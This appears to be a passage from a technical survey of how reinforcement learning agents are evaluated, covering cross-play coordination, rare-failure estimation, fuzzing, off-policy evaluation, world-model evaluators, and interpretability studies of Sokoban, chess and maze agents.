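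*K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) trains five agents with different seeds and pairs each with every other, which gives ten pairs. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), a leading self-play agent scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents that differed only in their seed. The researchers had picked this agent for its cross-play score, so a typical one would probably have done worse. The paper's own method, Other-Play, discourages private codes by shuffling interchangeable features, such as the card colours, during training. In a preliminary test with people, the Other-Play agent did significantly better than the self-play agent.

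Other-Play did not solve the problem in the three-player game. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) found that Other-Play agents averaged 23.98 in self-play, 17.36 in teams of three separately trained agents, and 12.18 in teams that included a bot trained to imitate people. The lower score with the bot shows that agents trained with the same algorithm can play better with each other than with outsiders. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) follows up by testing whether such algorithms are robust to differences in implementation as well as seed. The study of K-level reasoning also used outside partners, including a bot that mostly gives hints about rank and one that imitates people.

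Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen, is the other standard test. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and Ho, 2019) found that agents trained by self-play did very well when paired with copies of themselves. When paired with a model of human play, they did significantly worse than agents trained to work with that model.

A low score with a new partner can come from an unfamiliar situation as well as from a clash of conventions. In *OvercookedV2* (2025), people left plates on several counters in the simplest kitchen. The agents could still have made more soup, but some stood in a corner or kept picking up and putting down the same onion, apparently because their usual partner had never created that situation. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) changed the kitchen as well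 as the partner. On 100 new layouts, agents trained in a single kitchen failed, including those from methods designed to produce adaptable partners, while agents trained with varied kitchens and partners did best.

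## Estimating performance when trials are costly or failures are rare

Most of the tests described so far take thousands of episodes. That is practical in a video game, but a robotics company pays for every trial, and a hospital cannot let an untested policy treat patients. Rare failures make the problem worse, because a dangerous agent may run for a very long time before it fails. Evaluators therefore try to learn more from each trial or avoid real trials altogether.

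### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent completes n independent episodes without failing. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 episodes without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. A single failure among the 1,000 would raise that upper bound to about 0.47%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million episodes without a failure.

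*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a carmaker that considers one crash worse than the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. By the formula above, the carmaker would need about 300 million test miles without a crash to show that the car is worth deploying. The result would hold only for the mix of conditions in the test.

### Searching for failures

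Uesato and colleagues wanted to find failures with far fewer episodes. One of their agents controlled a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. A typical version fell once in 110,000 episodes after training on about 300,000, so its own failures were too rare to learn from. Earlier checkpoints fell more often, so the team used their failures instead:

1. During training, record each episode's starting conditions, whether the agent failed, how far training had progressed and how much random exploration the agent was using.
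2. Train a neural network on these records to predict the probability of failure.
3. Draw many random starting conditions and run the final agent from the one with the highest predicted risk.
4. Repeat with new draws until the agent fails.

The starting condition was a standing pose for the humanoid and the track shape for a simulated car. The car failed if it hit a wall. The table shows the median, across five agents, of the expected number of episodes needed to find one failure.

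| Task | Random testing | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |

On the humanoid task, random testing took 77 hours on average to find a failure. Guided search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. A simpler method, rerunning the situations in which the agent had failed during training, often beat random testing. But one humanoid agent had learned to handle all of those situations and still failed in others.

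Guided search deliberately picks hard cases, so the share of tests that end in failure is much higher than the agent's true failure rate. To recover the true rate, the evaluator has to control how likely each case is to be picked. Uesato and colleagues draw random starting conditions and accept each one with probability h, the square root of its predicted risk. They then estimate

failure rate = H × (1/n) × sum of (failureᵢ / hᵢ)

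where failureᵢ is 1 if test i ended in failure and 0 otherwise, and H is the average of h over ordinary starting conditions.

Suppose 90% of tracks are gentle, with h = 0.1, and 10% are sharp, with h = 0.9. H is then 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and half of the accepted tracks are gentle and half are sharp. In 1,000 tests, the car crashes on 1 of 500 gentle tracks and 20 of 500 sharp ones, a raw crash rate of 2.1%. The gentle crash counts as 0.18/0.1 = 1.8 and each sharp one as 0.18/0.9 = 0.2, so the estimate is (1.8 + 4)/1,000 = 0.58%. Weighting the crash rate on each kind of track by how common that kind is gives the same result, 0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 4% = 0.58%.

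A poor predictor makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, provided that every condition in which the agent can fail has some chance of being picked. If a dangerous track is very unlikely to be picked, most evaluations will miss it and give a failure rate that is too low, while a few will include it with an enormous weight.

Guided testing needed 750 episodes on the driving task to get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence, while random testing needed 11,000. On the humanoid task, guided testing needed 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000. The researchers also compared 50 checkpoints of a humanoid agent. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those. Guided testing picked one that was more than three times as reliable. Picking the last checkpoint would have been risky, because reliability rose and fell during training.

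The method assumes that the final agent fails in much the same situations as its predecessors. If a new kind of failure appeared late in training, the predictor would have few examples of it.

### Fuzzing

Software testers use *fuzzing*, feeding a program large numbers of altered inputs to make it crash. For a reinforcement learning agent, the input is usually a starting state or a description of the environment. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) compared five fuzzers with random testing on one agent in each of three environments: Mountain Car, a two-legged walker on rough ground, and the driving simulator CARLA. Each method had five 12-hour runs.

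A difficult input may be impossible for any agent, so the researchers counted a failure only if a second, independently trained agent succeeded from the same start. This check also discards real weaknesses that the two agents share. "Crash" here includes cases where a car is too slow to reach its destination. The table gives the average number of distinct crashes. The last column gives the number of groups after the researchers sorted the CARLA crashes by how the car behaved.

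| Method | Mountain Car | Walker | CARLA | Kinds of crash in CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 | 2.0 |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 | 4.2 |
| G-Model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 | 10.4 |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 97 | 77 | 8.4 |

MDPFuzz found the most crashes in every environment, but its crashes in CARLA were very similar to one another. Random testing, which many earlier papers left out of their comparisons, came second in the two simpler environments because it was fast. On the walker it ran about 445,000 tests, while SeqDivFuzz ran about 7,400 because it spends time checking whether each test resembles earlier ones. The CARLA simulator is slow, so every method ran roughly 2,000 tests there and choosing tests well mattered more. MDPFuzz's lead in CARLA is uncertain because the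 standard deviation of its crash count across runs was 55% of the average.

When only a few tests can be run, the share of tests that end in a crash matters more than the number of crashes per hour. QDFuzz had the highest share on the walker, at 5.6%, compared with 3.3% for MDPFuzz and 1.8% for random testing. None of these shares estimates how often the agent would fail in ordinary use, because the fuzzers do not correct for how they chose their tests.

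Kang and colleagues then retrained the walker on the crashes that each method had found. After the walker was retrained on QDFuzz's crashes, QDFuzz found 41.5% fewer crashes, but MDPFuzz found 30.7% more, and the failure rate on separate random tests rose from 1.6% to 1.9%. A developer who rechecked the agent only with QDFuzz would have thought it safer. SeqDivFuzz had found by far the fewest crashes, but retraining on them reduced the number that every method found, by between 2% and 79.5%. Which crashes an agent is retrained on may therefore matter more than how many there are.

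The team also trained classifiers that warned of a crash with at least 93% accuracy, even on crashes found by other fuzzers. The crash examples came from the last 25 steps before the robot fell, when it may already have been off balance, so the accuracy does not show how early a warning would come.

### Estimating a policy's value from someone else's data

*Off-policy evaluation* uses a log of past decisions and their outcomes to estimate the return of a new policy without running it. The log could be a hospital's records of what its doctors did and what happened to the patients. The policy that produced the log, here the doctors' way of choosing treatments, is called the *logging policy*.

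*Importance sampling* gives more weight to logged episodes that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. For N episodes of T steps each, the estimate is

V = (1/N) × sum of wᵢGᵢ

wᵢ = π(a₁|s₁)/μ(a₁|s₁) × … × π(a_T|s_T)/μ(a_T|s_T)

where Gᵢ is the return of episode i, π(a|s) is the probability that the new policy takes action a in state s, and μ(a|s) is the same probability for the logging policy. The correction in guided failure search works on the same principle, but it involves only one choice per episode.

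Suppose there are two actions, and the logging policy takes action A with probability 0.1 while the new policy takes it with probability 0.9. Each A in an episode multiplies its weight by 9, and each B multiplies it by 1/9. An episode of ten As has a weight of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. The new policy would produce this episode 35% of the time, but the logging policy would produce it once in 10 billion episodes. A realistic log therefore contains none, and the estimate is close to zero. If one did appear, the estimate would be far too large. The method is unbiased only in the sense that these errors cancel out over all possible logs.

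Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N. This adds some bias but usually makes the estimate more stable. Both versions fail if the logging policy never takes an action that the new policy would take, because the data then contain no examples of that action to reweight.

*Fitted Q evaluation* avoids multiplying weights. It learns a function Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the new policy afterwards:

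1. Set Q to zero everywhere.
2. For each logged step, compute a target: the reward plus the discounted average of Q over the actions the new policy might take next.
3. Fit Q to these targets.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until Q settles.

If the last action in an episode earned 10 points, the first pass gives that action a value of 10. The second pass carries that value back to the previous action, weighted by the probability that the new policy would take the last action. The method can fail if the network is too simple to represent the true values. It can also fail if the new policy often takes actions that are rare in the log, because the network must extrapolate their values from little data, and each pass spreads the errors to earlier steps.

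*Doubly robust* estimators start from the fitted values and use the log to correct them. For each episode, the estimate is

V(s₀) + sum over t of γᵗwₜ[rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)]

Here V(s) is the average of Q over the new policy's actions, and wₜ is the product of the probability ratios up to step t. The term in square brackets is the error in the fitted value at that step.

Suppose a new policy makes a single decision and always gives a certain drug. Doctors gave the drug to 20% of patients, and it worked for 70% of those treated, but the fitted model predicts 50%. Each treated patient has a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, so the average correction is 0.2 × 5 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.2, which raises the estimate to the correct 70%. If the evaluator wrongly believes that doctors gave the drug to 25% of patients, the weight is 4 and the estimate is 66%, whereas importance sampling alone would give 56%. If the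 fitted model had correctly predicted 70%, the average correction would be zero whatever the weights. *GrowthHacker* (2025) states that, for one-step decisions, the estimator is unbiased if either the fitted model or the logging policy is correctly specified. It can fail when both are wrong, and large weights can make it unstable even when one is right.

### Which estimator works best

*Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2019) tested 33 estimators in eight environments. One experiment reproduced the two-action example above with 50 logged episodes. Each step earned a point for action A and lost one for action B. The table gives the squared error divided by the square of the true value, so an estimator that always returns zero scores 1. Each column heading gives the number of steps, followed by the probability of action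 A under the logging policy and under the new policy.

| Method | 10 steps, 0.1 → 0.125 | 100 steps, 0.1 → 0.125 | 10 steps, 0.1 → 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the logged returns | 0.0061 | 0.0054 | 4.0 |
| Importance sampling | 0.0006 | 0.017 | 1.0 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.0014 | 0.0010 | 2.0 |
| Fitted Q evaluation | 0.0018 | 0.060 | 0.66 |
| Doubly robust, with fitted Q | 0.0018 | 0.060 | 0.66 |
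| State reweighting | 0.0016 | 0.0005 | 0.014 |

The largest possible weight is about 3.5 billion in both of the last two columns, but the errors are much larger in the last one. A big difference between the policies at each step increased the errors more than a long episode did. The doubly robust correction made no visible difference, probably because the fitted values already matched the logged steps and the errors lay in situations that the log did not cover. State reweighting did best in the last column. It avoids multiplying ratios over a whole episode by estimating how much more often the new policy would visit each state, which is fairly easy in an environment this small.

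No estimator was consistently the most accurate. Voloshin and colleagues counted how often each came within 10% of the lowest error. MAGIC, which blends fitted values with doubly robust estimates, did so most often, at 30% of the time when it used fitted Q evaluation. Fitted Q evaluation alone did so 24% of the time, its standard doubly robust version 13%, and the best-performing kind of importance sampling 6%. On the Atari game Enduro, with episodes of 1,000 steps, none of the methods based on fitted values or learned models convincingly beat a plain average of the logged returns.

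An inaccurate estimator can still be useful for choosing between policies. Suppose three policies have true values of 10, 20 and 30, and estimated values of 110, 120 and 130. Every estimate is off by 100, but the *rank correlation* between the estimates and the true values is 1 because both put the policies in the same order. The *regret*, the value lost by choosing the policy with the highest estimate instead of the best policy, is zero.

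Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*, used all three measures to test six kinds of estimator on simulated-robot tasks. They found each policy's true value by running it for at least 1,000 episodes. The average rank correlation was 0.69 when the log covered many situations and the new policies were trained on it, but 0.25 on a second set of tasks, where the logs were often narrower and the policies were not trained on them. On those harder tasks, fitted Q evaluation had the lowest error and regret, but importance sampling and doubly robust estimators ranked the policies better. Practical logs often resemble those in the harder tasks, so good results under ideal conditions are weak evidence that a method will work in practice.

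An alternative to the methods above is to learn a model of the environment from the log and run the new policy inside it, but small errors accumulate over a long episode. *STITCH-OPE* (Goli, Gimelfarb and colleagues, 2025) tries to limit this by using a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to produce short stretches of behaviour and join them end to end. Each stretch is steered towards actions the new policy would take. The paper reports substantially lower error and better ranking of policies than earlier estimators on simulated-robot tasks, some of which Fu and colleagues had also used.

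Variance and bias remain problems in medicine. *Quotient DAGs for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) found that on simulated sepsis treatment, ordinary importance sampling failed mainly because its estimates varied too much, while fitted Q evaluation failed on one of the two benchmarks because it was biased. Researchers often respond by reporting results from several estimators. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) reports four, including a learned model, because each is prone to different errors.

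Agreement between estimators is less reassuring when they share components. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) compares a doubly robust estimate with a fitted one, but both use the same fitted values, so an error in those values can affect both. It also clips the importance weights, which limits their variation but adds some bias, and repeats the analysis without clipping. None of these methods can correct for information that doctors used but did not record, so a drug may appear harmful if doctors gave it mainly to patients who looked especially ill.

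Choosing and evaluating a policy on the same log also inflates the estimate, much as reporting the best of many checkpoints does. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) studies this "optimizer's curse" separately from its main comparison of estimators, which fits the decision rules on half of the data and evaluates them on the other half.

### Simulators and learned world models

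A simulator lets researchers run a policy as often as they like, but its physics is only approximate. This is one reason the four-legged robot that ran well in simulation barely moved in reality. A *world model* is a neural network that learns from recordings to predict what happens after each action, often as video. The policy chooses an action, the model generates the next images, and the policy responds to those.

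To check a simulator or world model, researchers run several policies both in it and on real robots, then compare the success rates. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) uses the correlation between the two sets of rates as its main measure. Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets follow a linear relationship, and Spearman correlation compares only the rankings. A third measure, mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), is based only on pairs of policies that the model ranks in the wrong order. For each policy, it takes the largest real difference in success rate among the misranked pairs that include it, then averages these differences over all policies.

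A high rank correlation can hide large errors in estimated success rates. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* tested language-model agents at five settings each. One agent's true success rate fell from 25% to zero, while the world model's estimate stayed between 77% and 79%. The rank correlation calculated from those five pairs is still about 0.87, because the estimates, though nearly identical, were mostly in the right order. The world model's training loss did not indicate how accurate its estimates were either. Researchers therefore need to report the error in the success rate as well as the correlation.

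World models for robots also tend to overestimate success. Both models tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks easier than they were in reality. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that a baseline model often showed a robot completing the task after its grasp had failed. Its own model, which had extra training to make the video follow the robot's actions, cut the average error in success rate from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. *DreamTrue* measured this error against a conventional simulator, so the result does not show how well the model matches real robots.

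*ProWorld* (2026) compared its model's estimates with real trials on 12 combinations of policy and task. The Pearson correlation was 0.95, compared with 0.67 and 0.33 for two other world models. Training on failed attempts raised the correlation only slightly, from 0.93, but it made the estimates less optimistic. According to the fitted lines, a policy that really succeeds 10% of the time would get an estimate of about 26% without failure data and 19% with it. *Physical Canvas* (2026) raised its model's average correlation with real results from 0.60 to 0.89 by adding supervision about the physical state during training. The gains were large on two of the four tasks and minimal on another, where the model had already done well.

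The highest correlation in these studies, 0.983, comes from *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), which compared six policies over the same 90 sessions each. The MMRV was 0.002, which means there were almost no serious ranking errors. But the video model received the first image and the policy's recorded actions, and the policy never responded to the generated video. Someone has to run the policy to get those recordings, so the result shows that the model can predict the consequences of known actions, which is easier than replacing the trial. *ProWorld* and *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) let the policy choose each action from the generated images, so an early error in the video can change the actions and images that follow.

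The judge is another source of error. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* used GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, to judge whether each of its 540 generated videos showed a success. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* checked its automatic judge against human labels on 48 real episodes.

A world model can also predict the success rate correctly but get the failures wrong. *WorldFailBench* (2026) therefore tests whether six world models predict how a policy fails and at what stage. On a real humanoid robot, the most accurate model depended on the task and the measure. One model's error in predicting the stage of failure was 0.83 for sweeping up trash and 0.40 for collecting clothes. Predictions of rare failures are even harder to check. A policy with no failures in 90 real sessions could still have a failure rate of up to about 3%, so a comparison with that many sessions per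 policy cannot show whether a world model predicts rarer failures correctly.

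## Looking inside an agent for what it knows

Evaluators cannot test every situation an agent will meet. If they knew what information its network holds and how the agent uses it, they could predict some of what it would do in untested situations. They often can't learn this from behaviour alone. An agent that walks around a wall may have a route stored in its network, or it may react to each square as it reaches it.

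A network turns an observation into an action by computing layers of numbers called *activations*. Researchers can mark which parts of the observation affect the output, train a classifier to predict facts from the activations, or change the activations and watch what the agent does. Changing the activations gives the strongest evidence because it tests whether the agent uses the information in them.

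### Saliency maps

A *saliency map* is a heat map over the agent's observation that marks the regions with the most influence on its output. One common way to make it has four steps:

1. Run the network on a frame and record its score for each action.
2. Blur a small patch of the frame and run the network again.
3. Colour the patch according to how much the scores changed.
4. Repeat for patches across the whole frame.

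Other versions calculate how sensitive the scores are to a tiny change in each pixel, or paint over a whole object with the background colour. Most of these changes produce pictures that the game would never show, so the network's response to them may not reflect how it normally works.

People also tend to read too much into saliency maps. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims from 11 papers that used the maps as evidence about agents. Forty of the claims explained the agent's behaviour, but only three came with a further experiment to check them.

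Atrey and colleagues tested the popular claim that Breakout agents learn to open a tunnel through the bricks and aim the ball at it. They trained an agent whose saliency map was bright at the tunnel. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels in general, the tunnel should stay bright wherever it is. When they shifted the brick pattern sideways in an editable copy of the game, the tunnel became fainter as it moved left and brighter as it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original saliency pattern. The brightness depended on the tunnel's location, so it was not good evidence that the agent aims at tunnels.

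In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the map often highlighted the displayed score as brightly as the player. The team changed only the number on the screen, for example by making it random or counting down from 3,000. The agent played worse to varying degrees, often because it died early, but the score's brightness on the map changed over time in much the same way in each case. The map had shown that the agent depended on the score, but not how. Finding that out required changing the game, as it did with the Pong agents that relied on the opponent's paddle.

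A third claim was that enemies appear brighter on the saliency map when they are close to the player. Before altering anything, Atrey and colleagues measured brightness and distance over 1,000 frames and found almost no relationship between them. They therefore recommend using saliency maps to suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them.

### Probes and AlphaZero's chess concepts

A probe tests whether a particular fact can be read off the activations. Researchers run the agent for many episodes, record its activations along with the correct answer to some question, and train a simple classifier to predict the answer. They leave the agent's network unchanged and test the classifier on new episodes. Most probes are linear, which means that they compute a score for each possible answer k as a weighted sum of the activations g:

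scoreₖ = wₖ · g

Suppose a network has two activations, 2 and 1. If the probe's weights for "left" are (1, −1) and those for "right" are (0, 2), then "left" scores 2 − 1 = 1 and "right" scores 2, so the probe predicts "right".

A probe can be accurate even if the agent has not learned the fact, because the probe itself may have learned to compute the answer. Researchers can check for this by training the same kind of probe on the raw observation. They can also train one on the activations of a network with random weights, since even an untrained network transforms its input in ways that can make some facts easier to decode. If the probe does much better on the trained network than on both controls, training has probably made the fact easier to decode.

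AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess through self-play, is a good subject for this because people already have names for many chess concepts. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) reports that probes could accurately predict many human concepts from the trained network, although it was not trained on human games. Probes began to predict many of these concepts at around the same time in training as AlphaZero's knowledge of openings developed rapidly. This timing fits the idea that the concepts help AlphaZero play, but both changes could also be side effects of general improvement. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), which studies AlphaZero in the board game Hex, mentions a continuing debate about what high probe accuracy means.

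Probes of this kind can find only concepts that somebody has thought to label. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a search of AlphaZero for chess concepts that people did not already have. The researchers chose positions to illustrate each new concept and gave them to four of the world's top grandmasters. All four did better after studying the positions. The concepts therefore seem to be useful, although four players is a small sample and practice alone can improve results.

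A probe can also read information that the agent never uses. The right-mover in the corridor might encode the coin's position only because the units that detect walls also respond to coins. To rule this out, researchers have to change the activations.

### A Sokoban agent's plans

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) combined probes with such changes to study an agent that plays Sokoban. In this game, the player has to push four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level impossible.

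The agent has no built-in model of the game. Its network has three layers, and each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. Before each move, the network runs through its layers three times, in passes called *ticks*. Earlier research had shown that agents of this type solve more levels if they have to stand still for a few steps first. Planning might explain this, but so might learned rules of thumb. Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences and chooses its moves accordingly.

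They guessed that the agent would store its plan square by square, and trained probes to answer two questions about each square:

- From which direction will the agent next step onto this square, if ever?
- In which direction will the agent next push a box off this square, if ever?

The correct answers depend on what the agent does later in the episode. The table shows how well the probes predicted these answers from the raw board and from the network's second layer. The measure, *macro F1*, runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to the five answers (up, down, left, right and never). A probe that always answered "never" would be right for around nine in ten squares on the box question, but would have a low macro F1.

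| What the probe reads | Agent's next step | Next box push |
|---|---|---|
| Raw board, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Raw board, 3 × 3 squares | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Second layer, one square | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Second layer, 3 × 3 squares | 0.89 | 0.95 |

Reading the neighbouring squares helped a lot with the raw board but very little with the network, so the network seems to store most of the answer for each square at that square's own position.

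Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stores its plan as a list of moves. They trained probes on an entire layer to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes had 64 times as many weights as the one-square probes, but did only slightly better than probes that read the raw board. The plan seems closer to a set of directions tied to places on the board than to a list of moves.

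To watch the plan develop, the team drew the probes' outputs as arrows after each tick. Paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at once. In one level, the first path showed a box being pushed down into a corridor, where it would have blocked the agent's way to another box. Over the next few ticks, the arrows changed to show a longer route that worked. When the agent had to wait five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, the arrows became better predictions of what it later did.

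The team also designed levels where the agent starts next to a box that it can push straight onto a target at the entrance to a corridor. Doing so is a mistake because the box then blocks the corridor, which has another box and target at its far end. The agent solved at least half of the levels without waiting when the corridor was shortest, but needed three waiting steps to do so when it was longest, at 14 squares. During the wait, the arrows extended from the far end of the corridor toward the entrance, and the agent's first move changed when they reached it. A search that covers a few squares per tick would produce this pattern.

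### Editing the plan

The arrows might still have been a by-product of some other process that chose the moves. To test this, Bush and colleagues added a probe's weights for an answer to the activations at a square:

g′ = g + wₖ

In the earlier example, adding the weights for "left" turns the activations (2, 1) into (3, 0). "Left" now scores 3 and "right" scores 0, so the probe's answer changes to "left". The experiment tests whether the agent's behaviour changes too.

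The researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent had to walk the route in one kind of level and push a box along it in the other. Without edits, the agent took the short route. The researchers added "never" to the squares of the short route and the appropriate direction to the first square of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size with random weights. The table gives success rates over 200 levels of each kind, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs.

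| Layer edited | Long walk: probe's weights | Long walk: random weights | Long push: probe's weights | Long push: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

A control is necessary because random edits succeeded about 30% of the time on average on the walking levels. The standard deviations were above 30 percentage points, so some random edits often drove the agent off the short route. The contrast with random edits was clearest for box-pushing edits in the third layer. The arrows drawn after these edits also followed the long route, which suggests that the edits changed the plan as well as the next move.

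Edits could also improve the agent's play. The agent solved none of 200 corridor levels unaided, but it solved most of them after waiting. Adding an arrow into the corridor, or one that pushed the first box out of the way, let it solve levels without waiting. During training, agents began to benefit from waiting at about the same time as the plan became readable. That timing is weaker evidence than the edits, because general improvement could explain both changes.

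The levels in these tests were simple and handmade. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used the same type of agent on hard standard levels and tested whether a more precise edit at a single step changed its action as intended. The "best case" column counts a success if the agent accepted any of the alternative directions without getting into an obvious dead end.

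| What the probe predicts | Prediction score (F1) | Edits that worked, average | Edits that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of boxes | 86% | 49% | 83% |
| Direction of agent | 72% | 7% | 21% |
| Next box | 74% | 6% | 15% |
| Next target | 54% | 5% | 13% |

The next-box probe predicted slightly better than the agent-direction probe, but edits based on either rarely worked. This suggests that how well a probe predicts is a poor guide to what drives behaviour. The agent may still use the information even when an edit fails. Each edit changed only one square at a time, so the rest of the network may have kept the old plan and overridden the edit.

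### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues later found much of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). They examined the network's 96 *channels*, which are grids with one number for each square, and found that 59 stored parts of the plan. One channel, for example, has high values on squares from which the agent will push a box to the right. Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 still cut it by 41.3%, so the larger number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

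The network builds a route roughly as follows:

1. It marks possible first moves next to boxes and last moves next to targets.
2. Small filters extend these marks across the board, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They favour straight lines over turns.
3. Obstacles produce negative values. The same filters carry these back along a path and erase routes that lead nowhere.
4. If two directions compete for a square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

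The filters place a mark where a box would land after a push, so they contain part of a model of the game's rules. The agent had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but it solved a 40 × 40 level after the researchers used this knowledge to make the filters 1.4 times stronger. The researchers found similar filters in four other networks they had trained separately.

The study also helps explain why the earlier edits often failed. The probes had put weight on channels that merely correlated with the plan. Directly editing the relevant channels redirected the agent in 86% of cases for box movement and 53% for agent movement, while edits using the probes reached at most 83% and 21%. The agent-movement channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, which limits how often editing them can work.

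Knowing the agent's plan can also change how an evaluator interprets its behaviour. The agent sometimes walks in a circle at the start of a level without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the plan was worse than usual when these circles began and improved about 60% faster during them than at other times. Forcing the agent to wait six steps removed about 75% of the early circles. The circles seem to give the network time to finish its plan, though an evaluator who saw only the moves would probably have called them mistakes.

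### Redirecting a maze agent

The experiments on learned goals included a simulated mouse that often ran to the top right corner of a maze instead of to the cheese. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) looked inside one of these agents, which had trained with the cheese somewhere in the 5 × 5 region at that corner. The researchers also tried to predict whether the agent would reach the cheese in about 5,000 new mazes, focusing on the junction where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. Always predicting that it would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. Predictions based on three distances, such as the straight-line distance from the junction to the cheese, were right 82.4% of the time. The agent therefore pursued different goals in different layouts, and which goal it pursued was partly predictable.

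About halfway through the network, the team found 11 of 128 channels that tracked the cheese. To test these channels, they replaced their activations with those from another maze. The agent's preferred action at the junction changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in that maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the route mainly through the cheese's position, but they also carry some other information.

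The researchers then set one of that layer's 32,768 activations, at a position they chose, to a large positive number. The agent often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This did not always work, but it worked better for places near the agent's usual route to the corner.

To measure this control, the team took the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct step along the route to the target, so that long routes were not penalised. The average across targets was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting real cheese at the target worked even better, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese. Deleting only these 11 channels therefore might not stop the agent from seeking it.

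### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that some agents must encode a model of their environment, whatever their networks look like. This world model is an estimate of P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. It need not be a separate network, and their proof gives a way to extract it without examining any activations.

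The proof makes several assumptions. The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, its rules do not change, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent sees the full state and doesn't act randomly. It accepts goals made up of as many as n subgoals in sequence, including choices between two such sequences. For every goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The error in the recovered probability is then at most

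√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For an event with a probability of 0.5, the estimate recovered from an agent that achieves 51-step goals as reliably as possible (δ = 0) is off by at most 0.1. The same bound holds for an agent with half the best possible success rate (δ = 0.5) if it can handle 101-step goals. Rare events are harder to recover. For an event with a probability of 0.01, the first agent's bound is about 0.02, twice the probability itself, so an agent can be very capable without encoding a rare danger accurately.

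In a simplified example of the recovery procedure, a door sometimes opens when the agent pushes it. The evaluator offers the agent a choice of two goals for ten pushes: the door opens at most k times, or it opens more than k times. The agent has to commit to one of them with its first action. If the door opens 70% of the time, the best agent chooses "more than 6" over "at most 6", because "more than 6" succeeds 65% of the time. It chooses "at most 7" over "more than 7", because "at most 7" succeeds 62% of the time. The evaluator can infer from this switch between k = 6 and k = 7 that the probability is about 0.7, and can estimate it more precisely by using more pushes.

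Richens and colleagues tried a version of this in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The average error was still low, and it fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. The theorem therefore seems to hold for some agents that don't meet its assumptions, at least in a very small environment. The researchers also proved that an agent that optimizes only the immediate result of its next action does not need a world model.

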